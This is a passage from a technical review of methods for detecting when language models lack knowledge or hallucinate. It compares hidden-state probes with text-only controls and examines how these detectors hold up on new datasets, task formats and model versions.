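- simple measurements: the number of characters, words, digits, commas and capitalised words, whether the question names a year and which one, and whether it ends in a question mark
- the same measurements plus the topic
- the measurements, the topic and a label for whether the fact is well known, obscure or recent.

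The probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best of the four. This slightly favours the probe, because its score comes from the best of 29 layers. When Kazei shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing to learn, the best layer still beat a TF-IDF classifier by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points one time in twenty. A margin of about one point is therefore not evidence that the probe adds anything to the wording of the question.

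Few studies of probes include a control for the wording of the question. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it also tests classifiers based on prompt length and TF-IDF.

Comparing a probe with a weak text classifier makes the probe look better than it is. Kazei acknowledges that hand-picked features probably understate what the text reveals. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), where the text included part of the model's answer, a fine-tuned language model was a stronger text classifier than one using simple features. Hidden states did not outperform every text classifier across questions, but they did help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, where the question's wording can't explain the difference. A probe on the last prompt token can't be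 tested this way, because it gives the same score whichever answer the model produces.

Someone deciding whether to build a probe should also compare it with a classifier based on the model's uncertainty. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe for a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a TF-IDF classifier, but only 0.03 higher than that of a classifier fitted to entropy (0.760 against 0.727). With 135 groups of problems, the 0.03 difference could easily be due to chance. Adding hidden states to a model that combined text and behaviour raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero.

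### ConfabQA: when old no longer means known

Benchmarks often mix easy questions about old facts with questions about events after the model's training cut-off. The model usually gets the old ones right and the recent ones wrong, so a probe that only detects dates can appear to detect knowledge.

Kazei's ConfabQA adds obscure old facts to break this link. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the cut-off, 153 obscure facts from before it, and 488 later events. One of the obscure facts is that Rod Steiger won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. When asked who won, Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else.

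Qwen3-1.7B got 62% of the well-known facts right, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the recent ones. In total, it gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals. Kazei then trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token.

| What the classifier predicts | Always guessing the commoner label | Best text control | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after the cut-off | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
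| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cut-off | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all questions | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cut-off | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The text alone is enough to date a question, because nearly every question about a recent event names a year. Accuracy was 94.0% using the words and 95.2% using simple measurements of the text.

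On questions from before the cut-off, the probe for correctness beat guessing by 32 points, and the text control did so by 29. The three-point difference is within the variation between test splits, and on obscure facts the probe did worse than the text control. Without that control, the probe's accuracy would have looked like strong evidence that the model encodes some information about whether it can answer correctly.

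The control is somewhat harsh because it includes a label for whether the fact is obscure, which isn't strictly part of the question's wording. Without that label, the probe's margin on all questions rises from 2.4 to 4.5 points. That is still small, and a popularity lookup could supply much of the same information.

It is less certain that the probe's lead over the TF-IDF classifier is larger for refusals than for correctness. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, and Kazei had Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade them with web search. The two models agreed on 87% of labels. Under Gemini's stricter labels, the probe's lead fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness, making the lead for correctness the larger one. The reference answers are also imperfect. An automated audit of 400 questions about recent events flagged 22 for a wrong answer or a false premise and 43 as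 ambiguous.

### What a refusal probe detects

Even if the refusal result holds, it is less useful for finding missing knowledge than it looks. All 147 refused questions were about events after the cut-off. Qwen3-1.7B also got 156 questions about earlier events wrong and refused none of them. The model seems to refuse when a question looks recent rather than when it lacks the fact.

The probe may be detecting little more than the first word of the answer. Kazei passed the probe's direction through the part of the model that scores possible next tokens, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Nearly all of the model's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so generating one word of the answer could provide much the same information as the probe.

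Steering supports this reading. Kazei pushed the hidden state towards refusal on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the push was about as large as the state, 97% of the answers began like refusals, but only 30% were refusals by the end. Forcing the answer to start with "As", without changing the hidden state, produced refusals 37% of the time. Pushing 30 refusals the other way turned 77% of them into wrong answers, so for most of these questions the model did not have a correct answer to give.

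### A larger signal in Llama

Kazei repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and ran some of them on samples of PopQA and TriviaQA. These samples had equal numbers of questions with and without correct answers. The table gives the probe's margin over the best text control, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ConfabQA | +2.4 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
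| Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | +7.4 | +16.3 | +2.2 |
| Correctness, PopQA | +4.4 | – | +24.9 |
| Correctness, TriviaQA | +9.6 | – | +21.3 |

Llama's small margins on ConfabQA probably have more to do with the questions than with the model. Llama correctly answered 81% of the questions from before the cut-off and 0.2% of the later ones, so a question's age was still a good guide to whether Llama could answer it. The text control reached 91.8% on correctness, which left the probe little room to improve. Similarly, Llama refused 97.5% of the recent questions it did not answer correctly, so always guessing "refusal" would almost always be right for those questions.

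On PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's probe clearly detects something that the text controls miss. Most of this signal separates right answers from wrong ones, since Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed the refusals. The probe could have been detecting refusals instead, because Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions and Qwen3-1.7B only 2%.

Size doesn't explain the difference between the models either, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's later training, which included examples of declining questions that the model had been answering confidently and wrongly. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing only the training.

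Kazei also tested the correctness probes on datasets they had not been trained on. Llama's probe beat always guessing the more common label by an average of 18.9 points on its own dataset and 15.2 points on the others, or 81% as much. Gemma's average margin fell from 13.1 points to below zero, and Qwen's fell from 8.7 points to below zero. These margins compare the probes with guessing rather than with a text control, so the 81% doesn't measure how much of the probe's advantage over the wording survives a change of dataset.

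### When the answer's wording gives the label away

Detectors that read a finished answer have a similar problem. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Four of the datasets supply prewritten correct and hallucinated answers in the prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control, which they call a text-embedding baseline, measures how similar the words of the hallucinated answer are to those of the reference. It has no access to any language model's internal state, but it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Because it needs the reference answer, it can be used to check a dataset but not to detect hallucinations in practice.

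A probe called DRIFT uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same dataset's questions.

The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, consist of freshly generated answers. The table shows some of the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier of true and false statements.

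| Method | Trained on labels? | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| HaMI | Yes | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| MIND | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| P(True) | No | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement of samples) | No | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Text control | No | 0.77 | – |

SAPLMA and DRIFT did well on all twelve models on HaluBench, averaging 0.88 each. The methods that need no labels did much worse, though some were above chance. Neither SAPLMA nor DRIFT beat chance on RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer is faithful to passages in the prompt. Failure on that test is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe can detect facts that a model never learned.

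Two of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's claims conflict with their own results. They write that the text control performs at chance on freshly generated answers, but their results give it 0.77 on HaluBench. If 0.77 is right, the two probes' lead over the text is about 0.14, not 0.41. They also write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. It is therefore unclear whether every method fails on RAGTruth.

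### Probes under misleading wording

Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain more information than a text classifier can extract from the wording. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the information a request requires must come from an outside source, whether that information needs processing, and whether the request would change something, such as a booking. They compared probes on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with three text classifiers, one of which used a sentence encoder.

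On 920 ordinary requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5–94.8% of the time, and the text classifiers 83.3–86.0%. Choo and colleagues also tested 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The request contains the answer, but the title suggests a need to check live inventory. Accuracy on these requests fell to 58.2–62.3% for the probes and 35.9–38.6% for the text classifiers, so the probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 7–9 points to 20–24.

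This is only indirect evidence about missing knowledge. The labels describe the request and are the same for all four models, so the probes may just benefit from a better reading of the question. The label closest to missing knowledge is whether the request needs outside information. On misleading requests for this label, Llama's probe reached 72.7% and the best text classifier 64.9%, a smaller lead than for either of the other two labels.

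### Errors learned from misleading associations

A probe can also fail because the model has learned to rely on a misleading association. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created 20,000 fictional people with attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. With an adjustable probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, they chose the attribute at random.

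Wang and colleagues trained small models on half of the fictional people. When ρ is 0, a model has no basis for guessing the birthplace of someone it wasn't trained on, and some detectors worked well. As ρ rose, the AUROC fell for perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention measure and a linear probe. At 0.9, most no longer worked reasonably well. The same happened when the fictional people were added to the training data of an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model.

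These models can be confident in an answer without having learned anything about the person in the question. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname is usually right, so a detector trained on correctness would learn to classify such guesses as knowledge. Training the models to decline questions about strangers also worked less well as ρ rose, and larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, did no better.

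Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why confidence thresholds fail here. In their simplified setting, labels are +1 or −1, and in some regions an association predicts the label 99% of the time. The average label there has an absolute value of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that, given enough data and some technical conditions, the output of a model that generalises well will approach this value in size, even for cases it has never seen. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 will therefore let the model's errors through. The proof doesn't cover probes, so the evidence against them comes from the experiments.

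They also looked for the effect in larger models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer by the number that mention at least one of them. If 30 articles mention both and 120 mention at least one, the score is 0.25.

As this score rose, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models became more confident and gave more consistent answers. On the two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector got worse, including the linear probe. In the group with the strongest associations, most detectors did barely better than chance. This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment because the researchers didn't control the associations, and questions with strongly associated answers may be harder to judge for other reasons.

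## Reliability on a new subject or dataset

A detector built on trivia questions may fail on medical ones, because the topics, wording and typical errors all change. Earlier results suggest this. The popularity rule for PopQA needed a separate threshold for each relation, P(IK) trained on trivia ranked maths word problems poorly, and only one of Kazei's three correctness probes kept most (81%) of its lead over guessing on new datasets.

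In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang studied when a question-answering system should decline questions from an unfamiliar domain. They predicted its errors from a mix of internal vectors, hand-written features and the system's own confidence. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues reported that error detectors trained on one dataset had only limited success on others.

### How to test a detector on new data

The simplest test is to train a detector on one dataset, the source, and test it on another, the target. Interpreting the result takes three AUROCs:

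- Source score: the detector's AUROC on source questions held out of its training.
- Transfer score: the same detector's AUROC on the target.
- Target score: the AUROC on the target of a detector trained on other questions from the target.

Suppose a probe trained on trivia scores 0.80 on held-out trivia and 0.65 on medical questions. If a probe trained on medical questions scores only 0.67 on them, the change of dataset accounts for just 0.02 of the drop, and the rest is because medical questions are harder for any probe. If it scores 0.80, the change of dataset accounts for the full 0.15.

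Someone with several datasets can train a detector on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each has been left out once. This is closer to real use, because people who build detectors normally collect as many labelled questions as they can. They have to choose the layer, the features and any penalty on large weights using only the training datasets, or the test will overstate how well the detector works on a new dataset.

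Both tests also need a text-only classifier as a control, trained and tested on the same data as the probe. If this classifier falls to chance (0.5) on the new dataset and the probe does not, the hidden states probably contain information that the wording doesn't.

Datasets that look separate may share questions. Jafar and colleagues searched nine medical datasets and found 29 pairs of near-duplicate questions between two sets from the same exam collection. They therefore also ran a test that left out both sets together, and the results barely changed.

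### Uncertainty markers on a new dataset

A rule based on uncertainty markers depends on a phrase like "fairly certain" meaning much the same on every subject. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven datasets, on subjects including medicine, law, maths and common sense. They prompted each model to express its confidence in words, then measured how often the answers with each marker were right. If a model used "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them were right, the marker would count as 80% confidence.

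Liu and colleagues used these percentages to predict accuracy on other questions. The average calibration error was 8.2% when the percentages and questions came from the same dataset, and 17.7% when they came from different datasets. For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence as a number, which gave an error of 16.6%. Markers were better calibrated than numbers in six of the seven models within a dataset, but worse in a different set of six on a new dataset.

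The main reason seems to be that a marker's accuracy varies with the difficulty of the dataset. The correlation between the two was 0.76 on average. Suppose that "fairly certain" answers are right 85% of the time on an easy dataset and 60% of the time on a hard one. A rule that accepts all of them would let through 15 wrong answers in 100 on the easy dataset and 40 in 100 on the hard one, even though the model's wording was the same.

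A rule could handle this if the markers at least kept their order, so that "fairly certain" was always more reliable than "probably", but they mostly didn't. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The most consistent model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 0.37.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found a more stable order of markers. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They measured how consistent each statement was with the model's other answers to the same question, rather than whether it was correct. The average gap between a marker's expected consistency and its actual consistency rose from 0.12 within a dataset to 0.20 on a new one, which resembles the earlier result. But the rank correlation was at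 least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models.

Much of this order comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a marker of its own. When they left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't fall for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of these models distinguished fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging, but not between one hedge and another.

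The two studies measure different things, so 0.21 and 0.68 are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that a rule for use on new subjects should check only whether an answer contains a hedge. A finer scale that ranks "probably" below "fairly certain" would need new labels for each subject. Even the simple rule is limited because models seldom hedge about facts they don't know.

### Probes on new medical and reading questions

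The most carefully controlled test of probes is the November 2026 study by Jafar and colleagues, which used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, with nine medical datasets and five reading-comprehension datasets. The medical questions came from health websites, patient forums, exams and online consultations. The reading-comprehension prompts included a passage to answer from.

They had the model answer about 650 questions from each dataset. They used a second model to judge the medical answers and scored the rest by word overlap with the reference answers. Then they trained logistic regressions to predict which answers would be wrong from the hidden state at the last prompt token, using the same layer every time.

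Probes usually performed worse when moved to a new dataset. The average AUROC fell from 0.624 on the source dataset to 0.558 on the target across the 72 ordered pairs of medical datasets, and from 0.759 to 0.709 across the 20 reading-comprehension pairs. A probe trained on the target beat the transferred one in 49 of the medical pairs and 15 of the reading-comprehension pairs.

Individual scores varied widely around the averages. A probe trained on MedQuAD, a set of questions from US government health pages, scored 0.81 on a set of African clinical questions. One trained on exam questions scored 0.38 on questions from an online consultation service, which is worse than chance. Some of this spread is noise, because three of the medical datasets had only 8 to 10 wrong answers among 130 test questions.

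Probes trained on one task were not useful on the other. Those trained on all nine medical datasets averaged 0.50 on reading comprehension, and those trained on all five reading-comprehension datasets averaged 0.49 on medicine. This is a harsh test, because the topic, the grading and the presence of a passage all changed at once. The two tasks also produce different errors. A model that answers a medical question wrongly may lack the fact, whereas a model that answers wrongly about a passage has more likely misread it. There is no obvious reason for a detector of missing knowledge to also detect misreading.

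### Pooling datasets and discarding features

Jafar and colleagues next trained probes on all the datasets for a task except one and tested them on the one left out. They compared probes that used all 2,560 numbers, or features, in the hidden state with probes that used 250, chosen either at random or by how well each feature separated right answers from wrong ones in the training data.

| Training data and features | Medical AUROC | Reading-comprehension AUROC |
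|---|---|---|
| One other dataset, all features | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets, all features | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| All other datasets, 250 random features | 0.677 | 0.788 |
| All other datasets, best 250 features | 0.689 | 0.807 |
| The target dataset, all features | 0.637 | 0.759 |
| All other datasets, words of the question only | 0.582 | 0.547 |

(The medical score for training on the target is slightly above the earlier 0.624 because the two tests chose the penalty on large weights differently.)

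Pooling recovered the performance lost when the dataset changed. With all features, the pooled probes did about as well as probes trained on the target, and sometimes much better when the target had few errors to train on. On one consultation service with only 8 errors in the test set, the pooled probe scored 0.83 and the probe trained on that service scored 0.48.

Discarding nine-tenths of the features improved the results further, and it hardly mattered which ones were kept. Features chosen by ranking beat randomly chosen ones by 0.012 in medicine and 0.018 in reading comprehension, and both differences could be due to chance. These margins also overstate the benefit of ranking, because they come from a different ranking formula for each task, and nobody could have known in advance which formula would do best.

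The likely explanation is overfitting. The linear probe had 2,560 weights but only about 1,700 training examples, drawn from four reading-comprehension datasets. Without a penalty on large weights, such a probe could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. It can therefore learn quirks of the training datasets, such as a topic on which the model happened to do badly. A probe with 250 weights is much less able to do this. Choosing features at random works because information about likely errors seems to be spread over many features, so a tenth of them still contains most of it.

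Two other results support this explanation. When Jafar and colleagues kept all 2,560 features but stopped the training early, which also limits overfitting, they got 0.691 and 0.795. Every probe trained with the usual method on all features also ended up with the strongest penalty available. An even stronger penalty might have worked as well as discarding features, but the researchers didn't try one.

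More complex remedies added little. Risk extrapolation, which penalises a probe for doing better on some training datasets than on others, scored slightly lower than the same training without the penalty. Selecting features that pointed in the same direction in every source did no better in medicine than selecting them at random.

Data from the target helped only a little. Jafar and colleagues used about 97 unlabelled questions from each target to adjust the training data, so that the features varied together as they did in the target. This raised one medical probe's score from 0.657 to 0.691, but most of the gain came from a single forum, and the same adjustment slightly lowered the reading-comprehension scores. Adding 50 labelled target questions to the training data of a full-size medical probe raised its score from 0.619 to 0.641, still below the score of a probe that used 250 random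 features and no target labels. The natural next step would be to combine labelled questions with fewer features, which they did not try.

Comparison with the text-only classifier gives these results some support. In reading comprehension, the classifier performed close to chance, and even the unreduced probe did far better. In medicine, only the smaller probes were clearly better than the classifier, since the unreduced probe's lead of 0.045 could be due to chance. All of these results come from one layer of one small model, and a medical AUROC of 0.69 would leave many wrong answers unflagged at any reasonable threshold.

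### Training on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *No Answer Needed*. They also read the hidden state before the answer, but used the simplest probe, the difference of averages. They trained it on TriviaQA with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested it on five other datasets.

They compared the probe with a text classifier (a logistic regression on vectors from a separate OpenAI model) and with the confidence each model stated when asked. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

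| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held out | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier was slightly ahead of the probe on trivia, but the probe led by 0.05 to 0.39 on every new dataset except GSM8K. A comparison on trivia alone would have suggested that the hidden states add nothing. A text-only control within one dataset can therefore understate what a probe adds, as well as show when it adds little.

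The probe failed on maths word problems, but not on arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?". P(IK) trained on trivia showed the same pattern. A word problem takes several steps, and a hidden state from before the first step may not yet reflect where the model will go wrong. This result may not apply to current systems that work through a problem at length, because the models tested got only 11–44% of the word problems right, and even the one reasoning model had no special prompt to reason.

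It is less clear what the probe detects. Its most confident correct predictions for one model concerned the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, so it may largely measure how familiar the model is with the person or place named. Looking up the popularity of that person or place might predict some of the same results, but the study did not include this baseline. Some models also answered "I don't know" to some questions, which the study counted as wrong. The probe gave these cases especially low scores, so some of its success may come from predicting abstentions.

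How well a probe transferred depended heavily on its training data. Probes trained on the narrower datasets sometimes transferred well, but their directions were mostly unrelated to one another. TriviaQA gave the best transfer overall, probably because its questions are varied and leave fewer quirks for a probe to rely on. Performance was robust with 160 labelled questions, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of more than 48,000.

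A probe can rank new questions well and still classify them poorly with its old threshold. Ministral 8B's probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on the questions about cities, but its accuracy with the threshold from TriviaQA was 50.0%, compared with 77.4% for a probe and threshold from the city questions. On GSM8K, all six accuracies were between 50.0% and 50.3%, although the models differed widely in how many problems they solved. The most likely explanation is that the study gave right and wrong answers equal weight and nearly every question fell on the same side of the old threshold.

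Simple rules sometimes outperform trained estimators even on a new subject or dataset. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, stated confidence reached 0.91 and the probe 0.84. But this was the exception, and for several models stated confidence was close to chance on most datasets.

### Removing shortcuts from the labels

Another approach is to change the training labels so that the probe cannot exploit the wording. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) does this with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Its probes read the hidden state after the model has answered.

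The method adds the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe has to predict whether the added word agrees with the facts:

1. A right answer followed by "True" counts as agreement.
2. A right answer followed by "False" counts as disagreement.
3. A wrong answer followed by "True" counts as disagreement.
4. A wrong answer followed by "False" counts as agreement.

The training data contain equal numbers of all four. If long answers are usually wrong, a probe trained on an ordinary dataset could score well by measuring length. Here, half of the long answers are labelled "agreement" and half "disagreement", so length alone does not predict the label. The probe has to combine the added word with some representation of whether the answer is right.

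Bhandari and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA and on questions from HaluEval. Averaged over the three models, the new probes scored 0.73 on TriviaQA, 0.71 on HaluEval and 0.63 on PopQA. Ordinary probes at the end of the answer scored 0.71, 0.65 and 0.59. The new probes scored higher than the ordinary probes in five of the six tests on new datasets.

This is encouraging, but the two kinds of probe differ in more than their labels. They read different positions in the text, and their AUROCs measure performance on different tasks, since one predicts agreement with an added word and the other correctness. The correctness labels came from approximate text matching, which marks requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the models made many such requests on PopQA.

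Bhandari and colleagues also found that a small neural network usually transferred better than a linear probe, but Srey and colleagues found that more complex probes generally did worse on new datasets. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Srey and colleagues had about 800 labelled answers per dataset, while Bhandari and colleagues had at least 643,000 training pairs for each model. With only a few hundred labels, a linear probe is the safer choice.

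Another way to make a probe sturdier is to train it on disturbed inputs. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewords questions and adds noise to hidden states in increasing amounts, and penalises the probe if its confidence does not fall as the disturbance grows. The method assumes that answers based on solid knowledge should survive small disturbances. These probes had a higher area under the precision–recall curve than ordinary ones in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the area rose from 0.79 to 0.86. However, these scores were measured within a dataset, and rewording a trivia question does not change its subject, so they are little evidence of how well the probes would work on medicine or law.

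### When the format changes

The less favourable studies change the form of the task as well as the subject. Srey and colleagues measured the two kinds of change separately by grouping seven datasets into short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A probe on Qwen-3-8B's last hidden state averaged 0.79 on other datasets of the same format, but 0.60 on datasets of a different format. A probe that measured how much attention goes to the prompt was one of the best within a format, but it fell from 0.82 to 0.55 when the format changed.

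One feature, "internal variance", transferred much better across formats. It combines entropy with two measures of how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and it scored 0.76 within a format and 0.75 across formats. But the ranking of the features changed substantially when Srey and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B, so it would be premature to adopt internal variance because of these scores.

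They also found that training can make a probe read a signal in the wrong direction, a problem that a hand-written rule avoids. When a probe reads a single number, training decides little more than whether high or low values indicate a wrong answer and where to put the threshold. For two of the numbers tested this way, probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. This may also be why a probe on entropy alone averaged 0.39, worse than chance, on other datasets of the same format. A hand-written entropy rule fixes the direction in advance and always treats high entropy as a warning.

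Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, got similarly poor results across formats. Their method adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, which adjust the hidden states to suit the probe while the model stays fixed. It usually beat an ordinary linear probe when both were trained and tested on the same dataset. They also trained on two of three datasets (trivia, maths word problems and multiple-choice medical questions) and tested on the third. The new probes scored 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medicine and 0.52 on maths, while the linear probes scored 0.55, 0.51 and 0.57 respectively. Pooling datasets had worked for Jafar and colleagues, but their training datasets had the same format as the target.

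Detectors of unanswerable questions have the same difficulty. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 that detected, with about 90% accuracy, questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. They then tested the probes on other kinds of unanswerable question. In one set, the question is the value of n × t, but the prompt gives values only for n and u. In another, the question is whether the model knows the age of a person mentioned in the news, and the model can give the age of a celebrity but not of a stranger.

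At one layer, the linear probe did well on the equations but badly on the celebrity questions. The second result is discouraging for detecting what a model doesn't know, because the celebrity questions depend on what the model has learned. Single features from a sparse autoencoder were less accurate on the original questions, at about 80%, and their accuracy was just as inconsistent on the other datasets. Some features did work well on the celebrity questions, but training on passages didn't find them.

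Two further studies from 2026, as Jafar and colleagues describe them, fit this pattern. Duan tested probes across datasets in three model families and found that they transferred better within a task family than across task families. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto separated the effects of three changes in medical questions and found that a new dataset reduced reliability more than a new medical specialty or a different style of language. A new subject in a familiar format is therefore probably a smaller risk than a familiar subject in a new format, although few studies vary subject and format separately.

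### A rule and a probe on the same shift

Another experiment by Srey and colleagues compared rules and trained estimators more directly. They had Qwen-3-8B write biographies, then split the texts into single claims and labelled each one true or false. They trained probes on 256 claims and tested the probes on eight other collections, including a second set of biographies as well as texts about books, cities, inventions and films. They compared the probes with entropy and perplexity, which need no training.

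| Detector | AUROC on the first biographies | Average AUROC on eight other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Probe on attention to the prompt | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Probe on internal variance | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The best probe scored 0.11 higher than entropy on the kind of text it was trained on, but 0.06 lower elsewhere. The labelling changed along with the subject, because a judge checked the first biographies against reference texts but labelled the other claims without them. Only 33% of the claims in the first biographies were true, compared with 67–89% in the other collections. These differences may explain some of the drop in the probes' scores, but the entropy rule was tested on the same labels and its score did not drop.

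Broader training data narrowed the gap. Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven of their question datasets together and applied them to the same claims. On Qwen, some of these probes were among the strongest methods. On Gemma and Llama, measures that needed no training were often as good or better. The probes were trained without labels from the new texts, so an engineer could use them from the first day. The entropy rule can also be used from the first day, and it takes less work.

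### Scores before and after the change

The table below shows the main results. Scores are AUROCs unless the table gives another measure. The two scores in a row are directly comparable if they come from the same detector and model, with the same labelling method.

| Detector | Change | Before | After | Directly comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty markers, Liu and colleagues | To another of seven datasets | 8.2% calibration error | 17.7% calibration error | Yes |
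| Uncertainty markers, Liu and Cohan | To another of 11 datasets | 0.12 average error | 0.20 average error | Yes, but measures consistency, not accuracy |
| Probe before the answer, Jafar and colleagues | Between medical datasets | 0.624 | 0.558 | Yes |
| Same | Between reading-comprehension datasets | 0.759 | 0.709 | Yes |
| Same, trained on pooled datasets | Between medicine and reading comprehension | – | 0.49–0.50 | No matching score before the change |
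| Probe before the answer, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia to cities, people and medals | 0.78 | 0.84, 0.75 and 0.66 | Yes |
| Same | Trivia to maths word problems | 0.78 | 0.56 | Yes |
| True/false probe, Bhandari and colleagues | TriviaQA to HaluEval and PopQA | 0.73 | 0.71 and 0.63 | Yes |
| Ordinary probe after the answer, Bhandari and colleagues | TriviaQA to HaluEval and PopQA | 0.71 | 0.65 and 0.59 | Yes |
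| Probe on the last hidden state, Srey and colleagues | Same format, then a new format | 0.82 | 0.79, then 0.60 | No: the first score averages five models, the others come from one |
| Same kind of probe, trained on biographies | To eight other collections | 0.78 | 0.62 | Partly: the labelling changed |
| Entropy rule, Srey and colleagues | To eight other collections | 0.67 | 0.68 | Partly: the labelling changed |
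| Prompt embedding probe, Mrykhin and Malykh | To trivia, medicine and maths in turn | 0.86, 0.73 and 0.84 | 0.63, 0.53 and 0.52 | No: different models |
| Linear probe for unanswerable questions, Heindrich and colleagues | Passages to equations, celebrities and others | About 90% accuracy | Good to poor | Partly: the kind of unanswerable question changed |

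## Reliability on a new model or a new version

A detector built for one model may stop working when the detector's owner switches to another model, or when a company replaces the model behind its interface. An update can change what the model knows, how it words an abstention, and how its hidden states are arranged. Each of these changes affects different detectors.

| What changes | Detectors it can break | Detectors it leaves alone |
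|---|---|---|
| What the model knows | Popularity cut-offs and classifiers that read only the question | Phrase lists and other detectors of abstention |
| How it words an abstention | Phrase lists, reference sentences, refusal classifiers | Detectors that read only the question |
| The arrangement of its hidden states | Probes | Detectors that read only text |

A confidence threshold partly adapts to a new model's knowledge, because the new model computes its own probabilities. But training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, cite earlier findings that instruction-tuned models are overconfident compared with their base models. A threshold tuned on a base model may therefore let through more errors after instruction tuning.

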